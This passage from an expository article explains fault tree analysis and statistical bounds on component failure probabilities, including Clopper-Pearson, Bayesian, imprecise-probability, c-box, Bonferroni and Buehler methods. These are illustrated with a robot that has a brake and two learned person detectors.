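# Fault trees with estimated component failure probabilities, and what they offer systems with learned components

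## What does a fault tree compute, and what does it need to know?

A fault tree is a logic diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause one hazard in a system. If engineers have a probability for each component failure, they can also use the tree to compute the probability of the hazard. Engineers introduced the method in 1961 to study faults in a missile launch control system (Jahanian, 2025, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*). Its uses now include nuclear power plants, aeroplanes and self-driving cars (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025, *Fuzzy Fault Trees*).

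Early in the Apollo programme, a risk calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) describe this history in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which NASA published after it had resumed this kind of analysis.

### Events and gates

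The hazard at the top of the diagram is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are component failures or conditions, each with a probability. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An analyst builds the tree from the top down, asking at each level what could cause the event above. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's original manual, advises stopping at component failures for which data are obtainable.

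A tree built this way covers one hazard and only the causes of it that the analyst thought realistic. For that reason, Stamatelatos and colleagues think that a computed probability of one in a billion or less generally means the analyst has overlooked a more likely cause.

Take a mobile robot that must stop when a person steps into its path. It has a brake and two detectors, one working from a camera and one from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Both detectors are learned models, and the robot brakes if either of them reports a person. The top event T is that the robot fails to stop for a person. Write B for a brake failure, C for a miss by the camera detector and L for a miss by the lidar detector. Then

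T = B or (C and L).

All the probabilities in this robot example are per encounter with a person. Reliability engineers call this a probability per demand, as opposed to a failure rate per hour. It suits a relief valve, which either lifts or doesn't when the pressure gets too high, and it suits a brake equally well.

An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, an OR gate if at least one does. For two events X and Y the general rules are

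P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y).

If X and Y are independent, so that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, these become

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)

P(X or Y) = 1 − (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y)).

Fault tree analysts routinely assume that failures are independent. The usual defence, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023) gives in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, is that failures which go together must have a common cause, which the analyst should add to the tree as its own basic event. This works only if the analyst knows the cause. The independence assumption matters a lot at an AND gate. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors each miss 5 people in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person 25 times in a million, but if the lidar fails whenever the camera does, both miss the same person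 5 times in 1,000, which is 200 times as often. The assumption matters less at an OR gate, because the sum P(X) + P(Y) is never too low, whatever the dependence.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that is no longer a cut set. In the robot example, {B, C} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the brake failure B is enough by itself. The minimal cut sets are {B} and {C, L}.

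For larger trees, software finds the minimal cut sets by substitution. One standard algorithm starts with the top event in a table and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs, putting the inputs of an AND gate in the same row and those of an OR gate in separate rows. When only basic events remain, each row is a cut set, and the algorithm deletes any row that contains all the events in another. Jahanian works through this algorithm for an industrial shutdown system with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. The seven basic events give seven minimal cut sets, and one of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95 percent of the system's failure probability of 0.000045.

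With independent basic events, the probability of a minimal cut set is the product of the probabilities in it. Adding up the cut sets then gives the rare-event approximation:

P(T) ≈ P(B) + P(C) × P(L).

The sum counts an occasion twice if two cut sets occur on it. An exact calculation subtracts the overlaps of pairs, adds back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For the robot, the only correction is to subtract P(B) × P(C) × P(L). Without corrections, the sum can only be too high, which is the safe direction for an error. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the sum accurate as long as the basic event probabilities are below about 0.1, but warn that much software reports it by default even when the probabilities are higher.

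These formulas hold for coherent trees, in which an additional component failure never makes the top event less likely. Any tree made only of AND and OR gates is coherent, but a NOT gate can make a tree incoherent. Jahanian gives an example from earlier literature, in which an isolation valve should close when a gas pipe leaks. If the valve stays open, gas collects downstream and may meet an ignition source. If it closes, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve has to vent the gas or the pipe bursts next to a permanent flame. So when the relief valve has already failed and nothing ignites the gas downstream, the additional failure of the isolation valve prevents an explosion. A less reliable isolation valve therefore makes an explosion less likely whenever downstream ignition is less probable than a relief valve failure.

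The robot has no such case, and its tree is coherent. If the events are independent, raising the failure probability of the brake, the camera or the lidar can therefore never lower P(T).

### When one event appears twice

Skipping the cut sets and computing each gate from the results of the gates below it is fast, and it is correct as long as every basic event feeds only one gate. If an event appears in more than one place, this method can give the wrong probability, even if all the basic events are independent.

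Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg illustrates this with a small aircraft that has two engines and one fuel tank. The aircraft fails if both engines fail, and an engine fails if its rotor fails (probability 0.4) or if there is no fuel (probability 0.3). An empty tank stops both engines, so the aircraft fails if there is no fuel, or if there is fuel but both rotors fail. The probability of this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.412. Calculating gate by gate gives a lower answer because it treats each engine as if it had its own tank. Each engine then fails with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and both fail with probability 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.336.

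The error here is dangerous because it understates the probability of failure. Summing the probabilities of the cut sets {no fuel} and {left rotor, right rotor} gives 0.46, which overstates it because these events are far from rare, but an overestimate is safer.

One exact remedy is to carry the shared event up the tree as a symbol. If f is the probability of no fuel, each engine fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6f. When the two engines' probabilities are multiplied, f × f is replaced by f, because both factors refer to the same event. The product simplifies to 0.16 + 0.84f, which is again 0.412 when f = 0.3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, although the standard software can usually solve it.

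The robot tree has no repeated event as drawn. It would acquire one if an analyst put a shared power supply under both detectors.

### The robot's test data

Suppose the robot's maker has tested each component separately, with these results:

| Basic event | Trials | Failures | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: brake fails | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C: camera detector misses the person | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
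| L: lidar detector misses the person | a separate 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |

The obvious approach is to use the observed shares as probabilities, which gives P(T) = 0 + 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or one failure to stop in 40,000 encounters.

This number is misleading, mainly because it assumes the brake never fails. The maker saw no failures in 3,000 trials, but a brake that fails once in 10,000 uses would match that record about 74 percent of the time, and P(T) would then be 0.000125, five times the estimate. Even a brake that fails once in 3,000 uses would match it 37 percent of the time, and P(T) would then be about 14 times the estimate.

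The structure of the tree makes matters worse, because P(T) is most sensitive to the brake's failure probability, which the maker knows least about. Engineers rank components by importance measures, and two of those that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe put the robot's parts in opposite orders. The first is a component's share of the estimated hazard probability. The detectors account for all of that probability and the brake for none. The second, Birnbaum's measure, is the change in P(T) when the probability of one event goes from 0 to 1. This change is almost 1 for the brake and 0.005 for either detector. An error in the brake's probability therefore changes P(T) by almost the same amount, while an error in the camera's probability changes it by only 0.005 times the error.

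(There is a further gap. Nobody has tested the two detectors on the same people, so the product 0.005 × 0.005 rests on assumed independence and not on any observed double miss.)

### Chance, and ignorance of the chances

Two things are uncertain here. Whether the robot will stop at its next encounter is a matter of chance, which P(T) measures. Even someone who knew every failure probability exactly couldn't predict it. The value of P(B) is a fixed number that nobody knows. Doubt about that value is epistemic uncertainty, which another million trials would greatly reduce without changing the brake's reliability.

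The gate formulas deal only with chance and take the basic event probabilities as known, an assumption that Dang and colleagues call potentially unrealistic where reliable data are lacking or experts disagree. The Space Shuttle risk assessment shows how uncertain these probabilities can be. For one small part, a burst disk, the data table in the NASA handbook records no failures to burst. The analysts gave its failure probability a median of about 7 in a million and an error factor of 15, meaning they thought the probability might plausibly be 15 times higher or lower than the median.

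Stamatelatos and colleagues add that this uncertainty comes not only from limited sampling but also from data that may describe a different use of the component. They think the error from such a mismatch can often be much larger than the error from limited sampling. An example of a mismatch is a brake that was tested on dry concrete but is used on a wet floor.

Dependence also comes in two kinds. In event dependence, components tend to fail on the same occasion, as when fog hides a person from both the camera and the lidar. In estimate dependence, two failure probabilities share estimation error because they rest on the same data, as when analysts use one generic failure rate for several valves. Nuclear risk analysts call this second kind state-of-knowledge correlation.

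### Conformal prediction

The numbers for the detectors could come from a count of misses or from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Because the detectors are learned models, their developer can use this method to attach an error guarantee to their outputs.

Conformal prediction makes a trained model return a set of possible answers, called the prediction set, and limits how often this set omits the true answer, an error called miscoverage. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical system that narrows four diseases down to two at 95 percent confidence instead of naming one. The common "split" version, as presented in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), uses a nonconformity score, a number that is large when an answer fits the input badly according to the model. One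 such score is the negative of the model's estimated probability for the answer. The developer computes the score of the true answer for each of n labelled examples kept out of training, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores from low to high. If α is the tolerable rate of miscoverage, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.005, that is the 996th score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. The score of the new example's true answer is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores (ties aside), so it falls within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This holds however bad the model is, though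 a bad model produces large, uninformative sets. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the miscoverage rate with a developer's particular calibration set may exceed α. Calibration-conditional guarantees address this gap, which *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes depends on the size of the calibration set.

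If the robot brakes whenever the camera's prediction set includes "person", a camera miss is a case of miscoverage. α is therefore a candidate for P(C), but it may not be the right value, because the tree requires the probability that this detector, with this threshold, misses a person when one is present.

The maker needs to determine what these samples alone allow it to state about P(T), and with what confidence. An answer must include a limit on P(T) and how often the procedure that produced the limit would be wrong if the maker repeated all the tests many times. The figure "one in 40,000" is not an answer, because it comes with no stated confidence.

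## What do test results say about one component's failure probability?

The brake's 0 failures in 3,000 trials and each detector's 5 misses in 1,000 are both compatible with a range of failure probabilities. If a component fails k times in n trials, the observed share k/n is the value of its true failure probability p that makes that record most likely. But k/n doesn't show how many trials were run, since 0 failures in 3 trials and 0 in 3,000 both give zero.

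Statisticians have several ways of adding what is missing, and these often give similar numbers that mean different things. All the methods below use the binomial model, which assumes that the trials are independent and that p is the same in each. The chance of exactly k failures in n trials is then proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

### Upper confidence bounds

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, set out limits for p that would be correct in a stated percentage of repeated samples. Someone worried about a hazard mainly needs the upper limit. To find it, take each candidate value of p and work out how likely it would have made a record this good, meaning k failures or fewer. A very small p makes such a record almost certain, and the chance falls as p rises. The 95 percent upper confidence bound U is the value at which the chance has fallen to 5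 percent:

P(k or fewer failures in n trials, if p = U) = 0.05.

If n trials produce no failures, the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes U about 3/n. For the brake, that is 3/3,000, or 0.0010. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, a computer has to solve the equation, and the bound for each detector is 0.0105, about twice the observed share.

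The bound is right at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the true value of p. Because the bound rises with k, it falls below p only when k is so small that a count of k or fewer had less than a 5 percent chance. If c is the largest such count, every sample that gives a bound below p has c failures or fewer, so the total probability of those samples is below 5 percent.

Suppose the brake's true failure probability is 0.001. It then has a 4.97 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, in which case the maker reports a bound of 0.000998, which is slightly too low. Even one failure would raise the bound to 0.0016, which is high enough, so the maker reports too low a bound 4.97 percent of the time.

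For most values of p the error rate is well below 5 percent. If the brake's true probability is 0.0015, only a test with no failures gives too low a bound, and that happens 1.1 percent of the time. If the true probability is below 0.000998, the bound is never too low, because 3,000 trials can't produce a smaller one. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) describes the coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals (how often they contain the true value) as varying "wildly" with the true probability. It varies because failures come in whole numbers, so n trials can produce only n + 1 different bounds. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require intervals whose coverage never falls below the stated confidence. These intervals are wider than those from approximate methods.

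The 95 percent means that a company that always used this rule would publish too low a bound in at most 5 percent of its tests. The maker can't say that this brake's p has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.0010, because p either is below 0.0010 or isn't.

Under this rule, a bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

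### Beta distributions and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analyst describes the uncertainty about p itself by a probability distribution, which expresses degrees of belief. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a posterior distribution. The convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying this by the binomial formula simply adds the exponents, so the posterior is

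Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore works like an extra test record with *a* failures and *b* successes. From the posterior, the analyst can say that *p* lies below some limit with 95 percent probability, which a confidence bound doesn't allow, but this statement is only as reliable as the prior.

The results below for the robot use four priors. Statisticians have proposed the first three for people who know nothing about p in advance. The fourth is for a maker whose experience with similar brakes is equivalent to seeing 1 failure in 10,000 uses.

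| Prior | Brake: mean | Brake: 95% limit | Detector: mean | Detector: 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0091 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.00017 | 0.00064 | 0.0055 | 0.0098 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.00033 | 0.0010 | 0.0060 | 0.0105 |
| Experience, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.00008 | 0.00023 | – | – |

The three "ignorant" priors give nearly the same estimates for the detectors. For the brake, the results range from certainty that it never fails to a mean of one failure in 3,000 uses. When k = 0, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), so the only failures it counts are those the analyst assumed in the prior. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, calls Haldane's prior "too data-glued" because it treats anything that hasn't happened yet as impossible.

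A 95 percent limit from a posterior also may not be right 95 percent of the time. In *Singhing with Confidence*, Wimbush, Gray and Ferson (2021) tested this for the Jeffreys prior. They simulated many samples of 10 trials with a known p and, for each sample, found the lowest level at which the one-sided interval contained p. At some levels, the intervals contained p much less often than they should have. Those with a nominal level of 45 percent could contain it only about 33 percent of the time.

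The brake has the same problem at its larger sample size. If its true failure probability were 0.00065, 14 percent of repeated tests would show no failures, and in each of those the Jeffreys limit of 0.00064 would be too low. A Bayesian can reply that the limit is meant to be right 95 percent of the time on average over the components an analyst meets, rather than for every value of p. It achieves this if the true probabilities of those components vary as the prior describes. This defence is good when the prior is based on the records of a thousand similar brakes, but weak when the analyst chose the prior for lack of anything better.

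### Lognormal distributions

In nuclear and space risk assessments, analysts often describe a failure probability p by a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of p is normally distributed. They specify the distribution by its median and an error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median and also of the median to the 5th percentile. This description suits people who think about failure probabilities in multiples. Troffaes and Coolen, in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, remark that analysts often know these probabilities only to within a factor of 10 or more.

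The distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. If EF is the error factor, the standard deviation of ln p is σ = ln(EF)/1.645, and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). The Space Shuttle's burst disk, with a median of 7 in a million and an error factor of 15, has a mean of about 27 in a million. An analyst who enters the median into a fault tree as if it were the mean understates this failure probability by a factor of almost four.

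A lognormal can also serve as a prior. Suppose a handbook gives brakes of this type a median failure probability of 0.0001 and an error factor of 10. Before any tests, the mean is 0.00027 and the 95th percentile is 0.0010. The update is computed numerically because the lognormal, unlike the beta, has no simple formula for combining it with binomial data. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the mean falls to about 0.0001 and the 95th percentile to about 0.0003.

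That is less than a third of the Clopper-Pearson bound, although both use the same 3,000 trials. The handbook figures account for the whole difference, so the lower value is justified only if the brakes they were based on resemble this one and had similar use.

### Walley's set of priors

Walley (1996) avoids choosing one prior by using a whole set of them. Walley's example is a bag of coloured marbles with unknown contents, and the general method is the imprecise Dirichlet model. With only two outcomes, such as failure and success, it becomes the imprecise beta model. The analyst fixes a number s and takes every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1. Here t is the prior mean of p, and s is the weight of the prior, counted in trials. After k failures in n trials, each prior gives a posterior mean of (k + st)/(n + s). As t runs from 0 to 1, these means fill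 the interval

from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

The lower end is the estimate an analyst would get by adding s imaginary successes to the record, and the upper end is the estimate from adding s imaginary failures instead. Before any data the interval runs from 0 to 1, which reasonably expresses knowing nothing. After n trials its width is s/(n + s), so s real trials halve the initial width.

An s close to zero reduces the model to Haldane's prior and makes the analyst certain too quickly, while a very large s lets the analyst learn almost nothing from the tests. Walley recommended 1 or 2 and preferred 2, but Bernard considers the choice unsettled. The brake's interval runs from 0 to 0.00033 if s = 1 and to 0.00067 if s = 2. The detector's runs from 0.0050 to 0.0060 if s = 1 and to 0.0070 if s = 2.

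These are limits on the mean of p, or equivalently the probability that the next trial is a failure, and aren't confidence bounds. If the brake's true probability were just above 0.00033, more than a third of repeated tests would show no failures, and the upper end of their s = 1 interval would be below the true value. For a cautious limit on p itself, the analyst has to take the 95th percentile of the most pessimistic posterior, Beta(k + s, n − k). For the brake this is 0.0010 if s = 1 and 0.0016 if s = 2.

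The answer is a set of beliefs rather than a single belief. Following Walley, *Computing with Confidence* (Ferson, Balch and colleagues, 2013) compares the set's width to the disagreement expected among competent Bayesians. Even a long test may leave the set wide. Bernard gives the example of an event that hasn't occurred in 100 trials. With s = 1, the probability that its true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 can be anything from 0 to 0.905. For the brake, the probability that p exceeds 1 in 10,000 can be anything from 0 to 0.74, because a brake with exactly that failure probability would usually pass all 3,000 trials.

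Troffaes and Coolen propose using the model for the basic events of fault trees. They point out that reliability work is often about the worst case, so an analyst may need only the upper end of the interval.

One argument for s = 1 concerns when testers stop. Confidence statements depend on the plan for ending a test. Bernard illustrates this by asking whether a record of 8 successes and 2 failures shows that success is more likely than failure. If the plan was to stop after 10 trials, a process with even chances would do at least this well 5.5 percent of the time. If the plan was to stop at the second failure, it would do so 2.0 percent of the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testers would conclude that success is more likely under the second plan but not under the first, though the ten results are the same.

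Bernard reports that Walley later showed that statements from the model with s = 1 keep their frequency guarantee under any monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, once its stopping condition is met, no further results could make it unmet. Stopping at the first failure or after 3,000 trials is monotone, but stopping as soon as the observed failure share looks low enough is not, because one more failure could push the share back up. A maker who stops testing this second way can't rely on the result.

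### Confidence boxes

A confidence bound applies to one confidence level. For some problems, statisticians can combine the bounds for all levels into a single curve, called a confidence distribution. It looks like a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and each percentile is the upper bound at that confidence level. For example, the 95th percentile is the 95 percent upper bound. No such curve exists for a binomial probability. Ferson and colleagues attribute this to the data, which are whole numbers and can't determine a continuous quantity precisely enough.

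Michael Balch's solution, published in 2012, is to use two curves. A confidence box, or c-box, is a p-box for a fixed but unknown parameter (a pair of distribution functions, in other words) from which an analyst can read a valid confidence interval at every level. For k failures in n trials, the two edges are

left edge: Beta(k, n − k + 1)

right edge: Beta(k + 1, n − k).

A thought experiment shows where the two beta distributions above come from. Each trial gets a hidden random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the component fails if that number is below p, which happens with probability p. If there are k failures, exactly k of the hidden numbers lie below p, so p must lie between the k-th smallest and the next one up. Nobody can see these two numbers, but probability theory gives their distributions, which are the two beta distributions. The box has a width because the test results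 don't determine where p lies between the two numbers.

The same picture connects the box with Clopper and Pearson's bound. If there are k failures or fewer, the (k + 1)-th smallest number is at or above p. The bound is the value of p for which the chance of this is 5 percent. That value is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), the distribution at the right edge of the box.

Ferson and colleagues work through the case of 2 "successes" in 10 trials. A success is whatever event the analyst counts, which in a fault tree is a failure. The edges are Beta(2, 9) and Beta(3, 8). A 90 percent interval uses two levels 0.90 apart, such as 0.05 and 0.95. The left edge gives 0.037 at the lower level, and the right edge gives 0.507 at the higher level. The resulting interval is identical to the classical Clopper-Pearson interval. Setting the lower level to 0 gives only an upper bound, and the interval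 from 0 to 0.507 has 95 percent confidence.

For each of the robot's detectors, the edges are Beta(5, 996) and Beta(6, 995), and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.0020 to 0.0105. For the brake, the left edge is a vertical line at zero, because trials without a failure, however many, can't rule out a failure probability of zero. The right edge is Beta(1, 3,000), and its 95th percentile is 0.0010.

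These edges are also the extreme posteriors of Walley's model with s = 1. Adding one imaginary failure to the record gives the right edge, and adding one imaginary success gives the left. A 1964 result by the statistician A. R. Thatcher, recounted by Bernard, helps to explain why. Confidence limits for the number of failures in future trials agree with the corresponding Bayesian limits only if the prior is Beta(1, 0) for the upper limit and Beta(0, 1) for the lower. No single prior makes both limits agree, but these two priors are the extremes of Walley's set with s = 1.

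The interpretation still differs. Walley's set contains only beta distributions, each of them a possible state of belief. The c-box admits any distribution that fits between its edges, and its vertical axis shows confidence, not the probability that p is below some value. Ferson and colleagues call a confidence distribution merely a device for encoding confidence intervals. When the statistician Christian Robert objected that such a distribution either is a Bayesian posterior or makes no sense as probability, they replied that it doesn't have to be a posterior, because its purpose is to give intervals that contain the true value as often as stated.

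Wimbush and colleagues checked this in the simulation where the Jeffreys posterior had failed. The two edges of the c-box stayed on either side of the required error rate at every level, though the intervals were wider. In a companion paper also called *Computing with Confidence*, Ferson, O'Rawe and Balch compared the c-box with the posteriors from five "uninformative" priors for a record without failures. Four of the five posteriors fell inside the box. They add that other valid c-boxes may exist for the same data. Balch had counted this as a weakness, but the three are less concerned about it because ordinary confidence intervals aren't unique either.

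For one component, the c-box gives the maker nothing that Clopper and Pearson's formula didn't already provide. But analysts can carry whole c-boxes through a calculation, whereas with separate intervals the confidence level would drop at each step.

### Independent trials with a constant probability

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* defends exact methods partly by arguing that analysts can often be sure the binomial model describes their data. Whether the robot's maker can be sure depends on how the tests were run. The model can still hold if the detector misses more people in the dark. If the maker picks test encounters at random from those the robot will meet, each has the same average chance of a miss, and the bound applies to that average chance.

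Repeated trials on the same person or part are more of a problem. Suppose the camera's 1,000 trials were 5 images each of 200 people, and all 5 misses were images of one man in a dark coat. If the camera tends to detect a given person in all 5 images or in none, the evidence is closer to 1 miss in 200 than to 5 in 1,000. The observed share of misses is still 0.005, but the 95 percent upper bound rises from 0.0105 to about 0.024.

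The effect could be much larger for the brake. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 100 stops with each of 30 brakes, and the main danger is a manufacturing defect that makes a brake fail every time. The maker has then tested only 30 brakes for the defect and found none. The bound on the share of defective brakes is 0.095, almost a hundred times the 0.0010 that the formula gives for 3,000 independent trials.

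## What happens when every component is entered at its upper confidence bound?

The tests gave the robot's maker a 95 percent upper confidence bound for each component: 0.0010 for the brake and 0.0105 for each detector. The simplest way to bound P(T) is to put these numbers into the tree as if they were the true failure probabilities:

1 − (1 − 0.0010) × (1 − 0.0105 × 0.0105) ≈ 0.0011.

That is one failure to stop in about 900 encounters, whereas the observed shares gave one in 40,000. About nine tenths of the higher rate comes from the brake.

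The value calculated with every component at its upper bound is an upper limit on P(T) only if no other combination of probabilities within the bounds gives a higher value. Even then, the maker has to work out the confidence level of that limit, because each of the three bounds had its own chance of being too low.

### Why the highest inputs give the highest output

In a coherent tree with independent events, raising a basic event's probability never lowers P(T). Dang and colleagues prove this with hidden random numbers, much like those in the thought experiment behind the c-box. Each basic event gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and occurs if that number is below the event's probability. If some of the probabilities rise while the hidden numbers stay the same, every event that occurred before still occurs, and others may too. In a coherent tree, additional failures can't undo the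 top event, so every set of hidden numbers that produced the top event still produces it. P(T) is the probability of drawing such a set, so it can't fall.

The proof also covers repeated events, because an event that appears in several places has the same hidden number in each.

So if each component's probability lies in a known interval, P(T) is highest when every probability is at its upper end and lowest when every one is at its lower end. Two ordinary fault tree calculations give the exact range of P(T), however many events the tree has. Both calculations still have to treat repeated events correctly, or the upper limit can be too low. For example, a gate-by-gate calculation would give too low an upper limit for the aircraft with one fuel tank.

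The proof also requires component failures to be independent. If components can fail together to an unknown extent, the top event's probability, P(T), can exceed the value calculated from the upper confidence bounds.

### A pump system that isn't coherent

In 1982 P. S. Jackson described a pump system for which this shortcut fails. The hazard occurs if the sensor fails while the controller works, or if the pump and the controller both fail. A controller failure can therefore prevent the hazard as well as contribute to it. If each word stands for the failure probability of that component,

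P(T) = sensor − sensor × controller + pump × controller.

Suppose the sensor's failure probability lies between 0.0154 and 0.0615, the controller's between 0.0610 and 0.2441, and the pump's between 0.0040 and 0.0158. Naive interval arithmetic computes the range of each term separately and then combines them. The result, 0.0006 to 0.0645, is too wide because the calculation of the lower end uses 0.0154 for the sensor in the first term and 0.0615 for the same sensor in the second.

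Trying every combination of endpoints gives the exact range of P(T). If the probabilities of all events but one are fixed, P(T) is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, its value if the remaining event occurs and its value if it doesn't. P(T) is therefore linear in that event's probability, so its highest and lowest values are at the endpoints. Repeating the argument for each event shows that P(T) reaches its overall maximum and minimum at combinations in which every probability is at one of its endpoints. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) uses this argument for systems of any structure, coherent or not.

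For the pump system, the eight combinations of upper and lower ends give a range from 0.0125 to 0.0588, rounded outwards. The highest value comes from entering the sensor and the pump at their upper ends and the controller at its lower end. Entering all three at their upper ends gives 0.0504, so an analyst who did this out of caution would understate the worst case.

The number of corners doubles with each event and passes a million at 20 events. Random sampling takes less computation, but it understates the upper limit on the failure probability and so can make the system look too safe. A run with 1,000 random combinations from the three intervals gave a range from 0.0151 to 0.0556. This range is too narrow because few random combinations fall close to a corner, and even fewer would with more events.

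### How much confidence the result carries

The robot's tree is coherent, so P(T) is at most 0.0011 if none of the three bounds is too low. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. By the Bonferroni inequality, the chance that at least one is too low can't exceed the sum, 15 percent, so the confidence is at least 85 percent. This holds even if the test records are related. If the records are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

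To restore 95 percent overall confidence, the maker can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among the three components and compute each bound at 98.33 percent confidence. The brake's bound rises to 0.0014 and each detector's to 0.0123, and the limit on P(T) becomes 0.0015. If the records are independent, the maker can instead use the Šidák correction, which sets each level at the cube root of 0.95, or 98.30 percent, but the difference is too small to matter here.

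The maker doesn't have to divide the 5 percent equally. The brake contributes most of the limit, so it makes sense to give the brake most of the 5 percent. With 4 percent for the brake and 0.5 percent for each detector, the limit is 0.0013, still at 95 percent confidence. But the maker must choose the division before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the lowest limit would invalidate the guarantee.

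These percentages are guaranteed minimums. The true confidence may be higher because the Bonferroni sum counts every case where a component's bound is too low as a failure, even if the limit on P(T) is still correct. For example, if the brake's bound is slightly too low but the detectors' bounds are well above the true values, the errors can cancel.

In a large tree, this caution makes the limit on the hazard probability very loose. Suppose a hazard occurs if any one of 100 components fails, and each component has passed n = 3,000 tests without a failure. Each bound must then hold with 99.95 percent confidence, which raises it from 3.0/n to 7.6/n. The limit on the hazard probability is then about 0.22, even though none of the 300,000 tests produced a failure.

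### Buehler's limit

In 1957 the statistician R. J. Buehler published a method that sets a limit on the system's probability directly, without first setting one for each component. It extends the reasoning behind Clopper and Pearson's bound to several components:

1. Before the tests, rank all possible sets of results from best to worst.
2. After the tests, take each possible combination of component probabilities and calculate its chance of producing results at least as good as those observed.
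3. Discard every combination for which this chance is 5 percent or less.
4. Report the highest P(T) among the remaining combinations.

This limit is too low only if step 3 discarded the true combination. Step 3 does this only when the results are so good that the true combination had at most a 5 percent chance of producing results at least as good. Such results occur in at most 5 percent of repeated tests, so the limit is high enough in at least 95 percent of them.

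Now take the simplest case, a system that fails if either of two components fails, with no failures in n tests of each. No results can rank above these, so step 2 needs only the chance of getting no failures at all. If the component probabilities are p and q, this chance is

(1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^n = (1 − P(T))^n.

The two probabilities matter only through P(T), so step 4 reduces to the equation for a single component without failures. The 95 percent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3.0/n. Bonferroni's method requires a 97.5 percent bound for each component, which is 3.7/n, and the two add up to 7.4/n. (Carrying c-boxes through the tree gives about 4.7/n.)

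Bonferroni's limit is so much higher because it puts both components at their upper bounds. If both failed with probability 3.7/n, the chance of no failures in either test would be 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. Buehler's method excludes that combination because it makes the test result far too unlikely. In the example with 100 components, Buehler's limit is still 3.0/n, or 0.0010, compared with 0.22 for Bonferroni's.

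If the components had different numbers of tests, the smallest number determines the limit, because all of the system's failure probability might lie in the component with the fewest tests. Li gives an example with 6 tests of one component and 8 of the other. The table converts Li's results to limits on the system's failure probability:

| Test record | Buehler, 90% | Two 90% bounds combined | Bonferroni, 90% |
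|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.319 | 0.489 | 0.583 |
| 2 failures in 6, 1 failure in 8 | 0.685 | 0.802 | 0.856 |

In both rows, even the two uncorrected bounds give a higher limit than Buehler's method, although on their own they guarantee only 81 percent confidence.

### The ranking of results

For the two-component system without failures, any sensible ranking puts the observed results first. In general, the analyst has to choose the ranking, and the choice can change the limit a great deal.

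Ranking results by the estimate of P(T) they give when the observed shares are entered in the tree works badly for the robot. Suppose the lidar detector missed everyone and the camera detector missed 3 people in 1,000. The robot would then fail to stop for about 3 people in 1,000, even with a perfect brake. In 1,000 trials of each detector, the lidar would miss all 1,000 people, but the camera would have about a 5 percent chance of missing none. If it missed none, the estimate of P(T) would be 0 × 1 = 0, which ranks ahead of the robot's actual results. Step 3 therefore can't rule out a lidar that misses everyone, although the real one missed only 5 people in 1,000.

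With this ranking, Buehler's limit for the robot is 0.0030, twice Bonferroni's. A record with no component failures would get the same limit, because its estimate is also zero.

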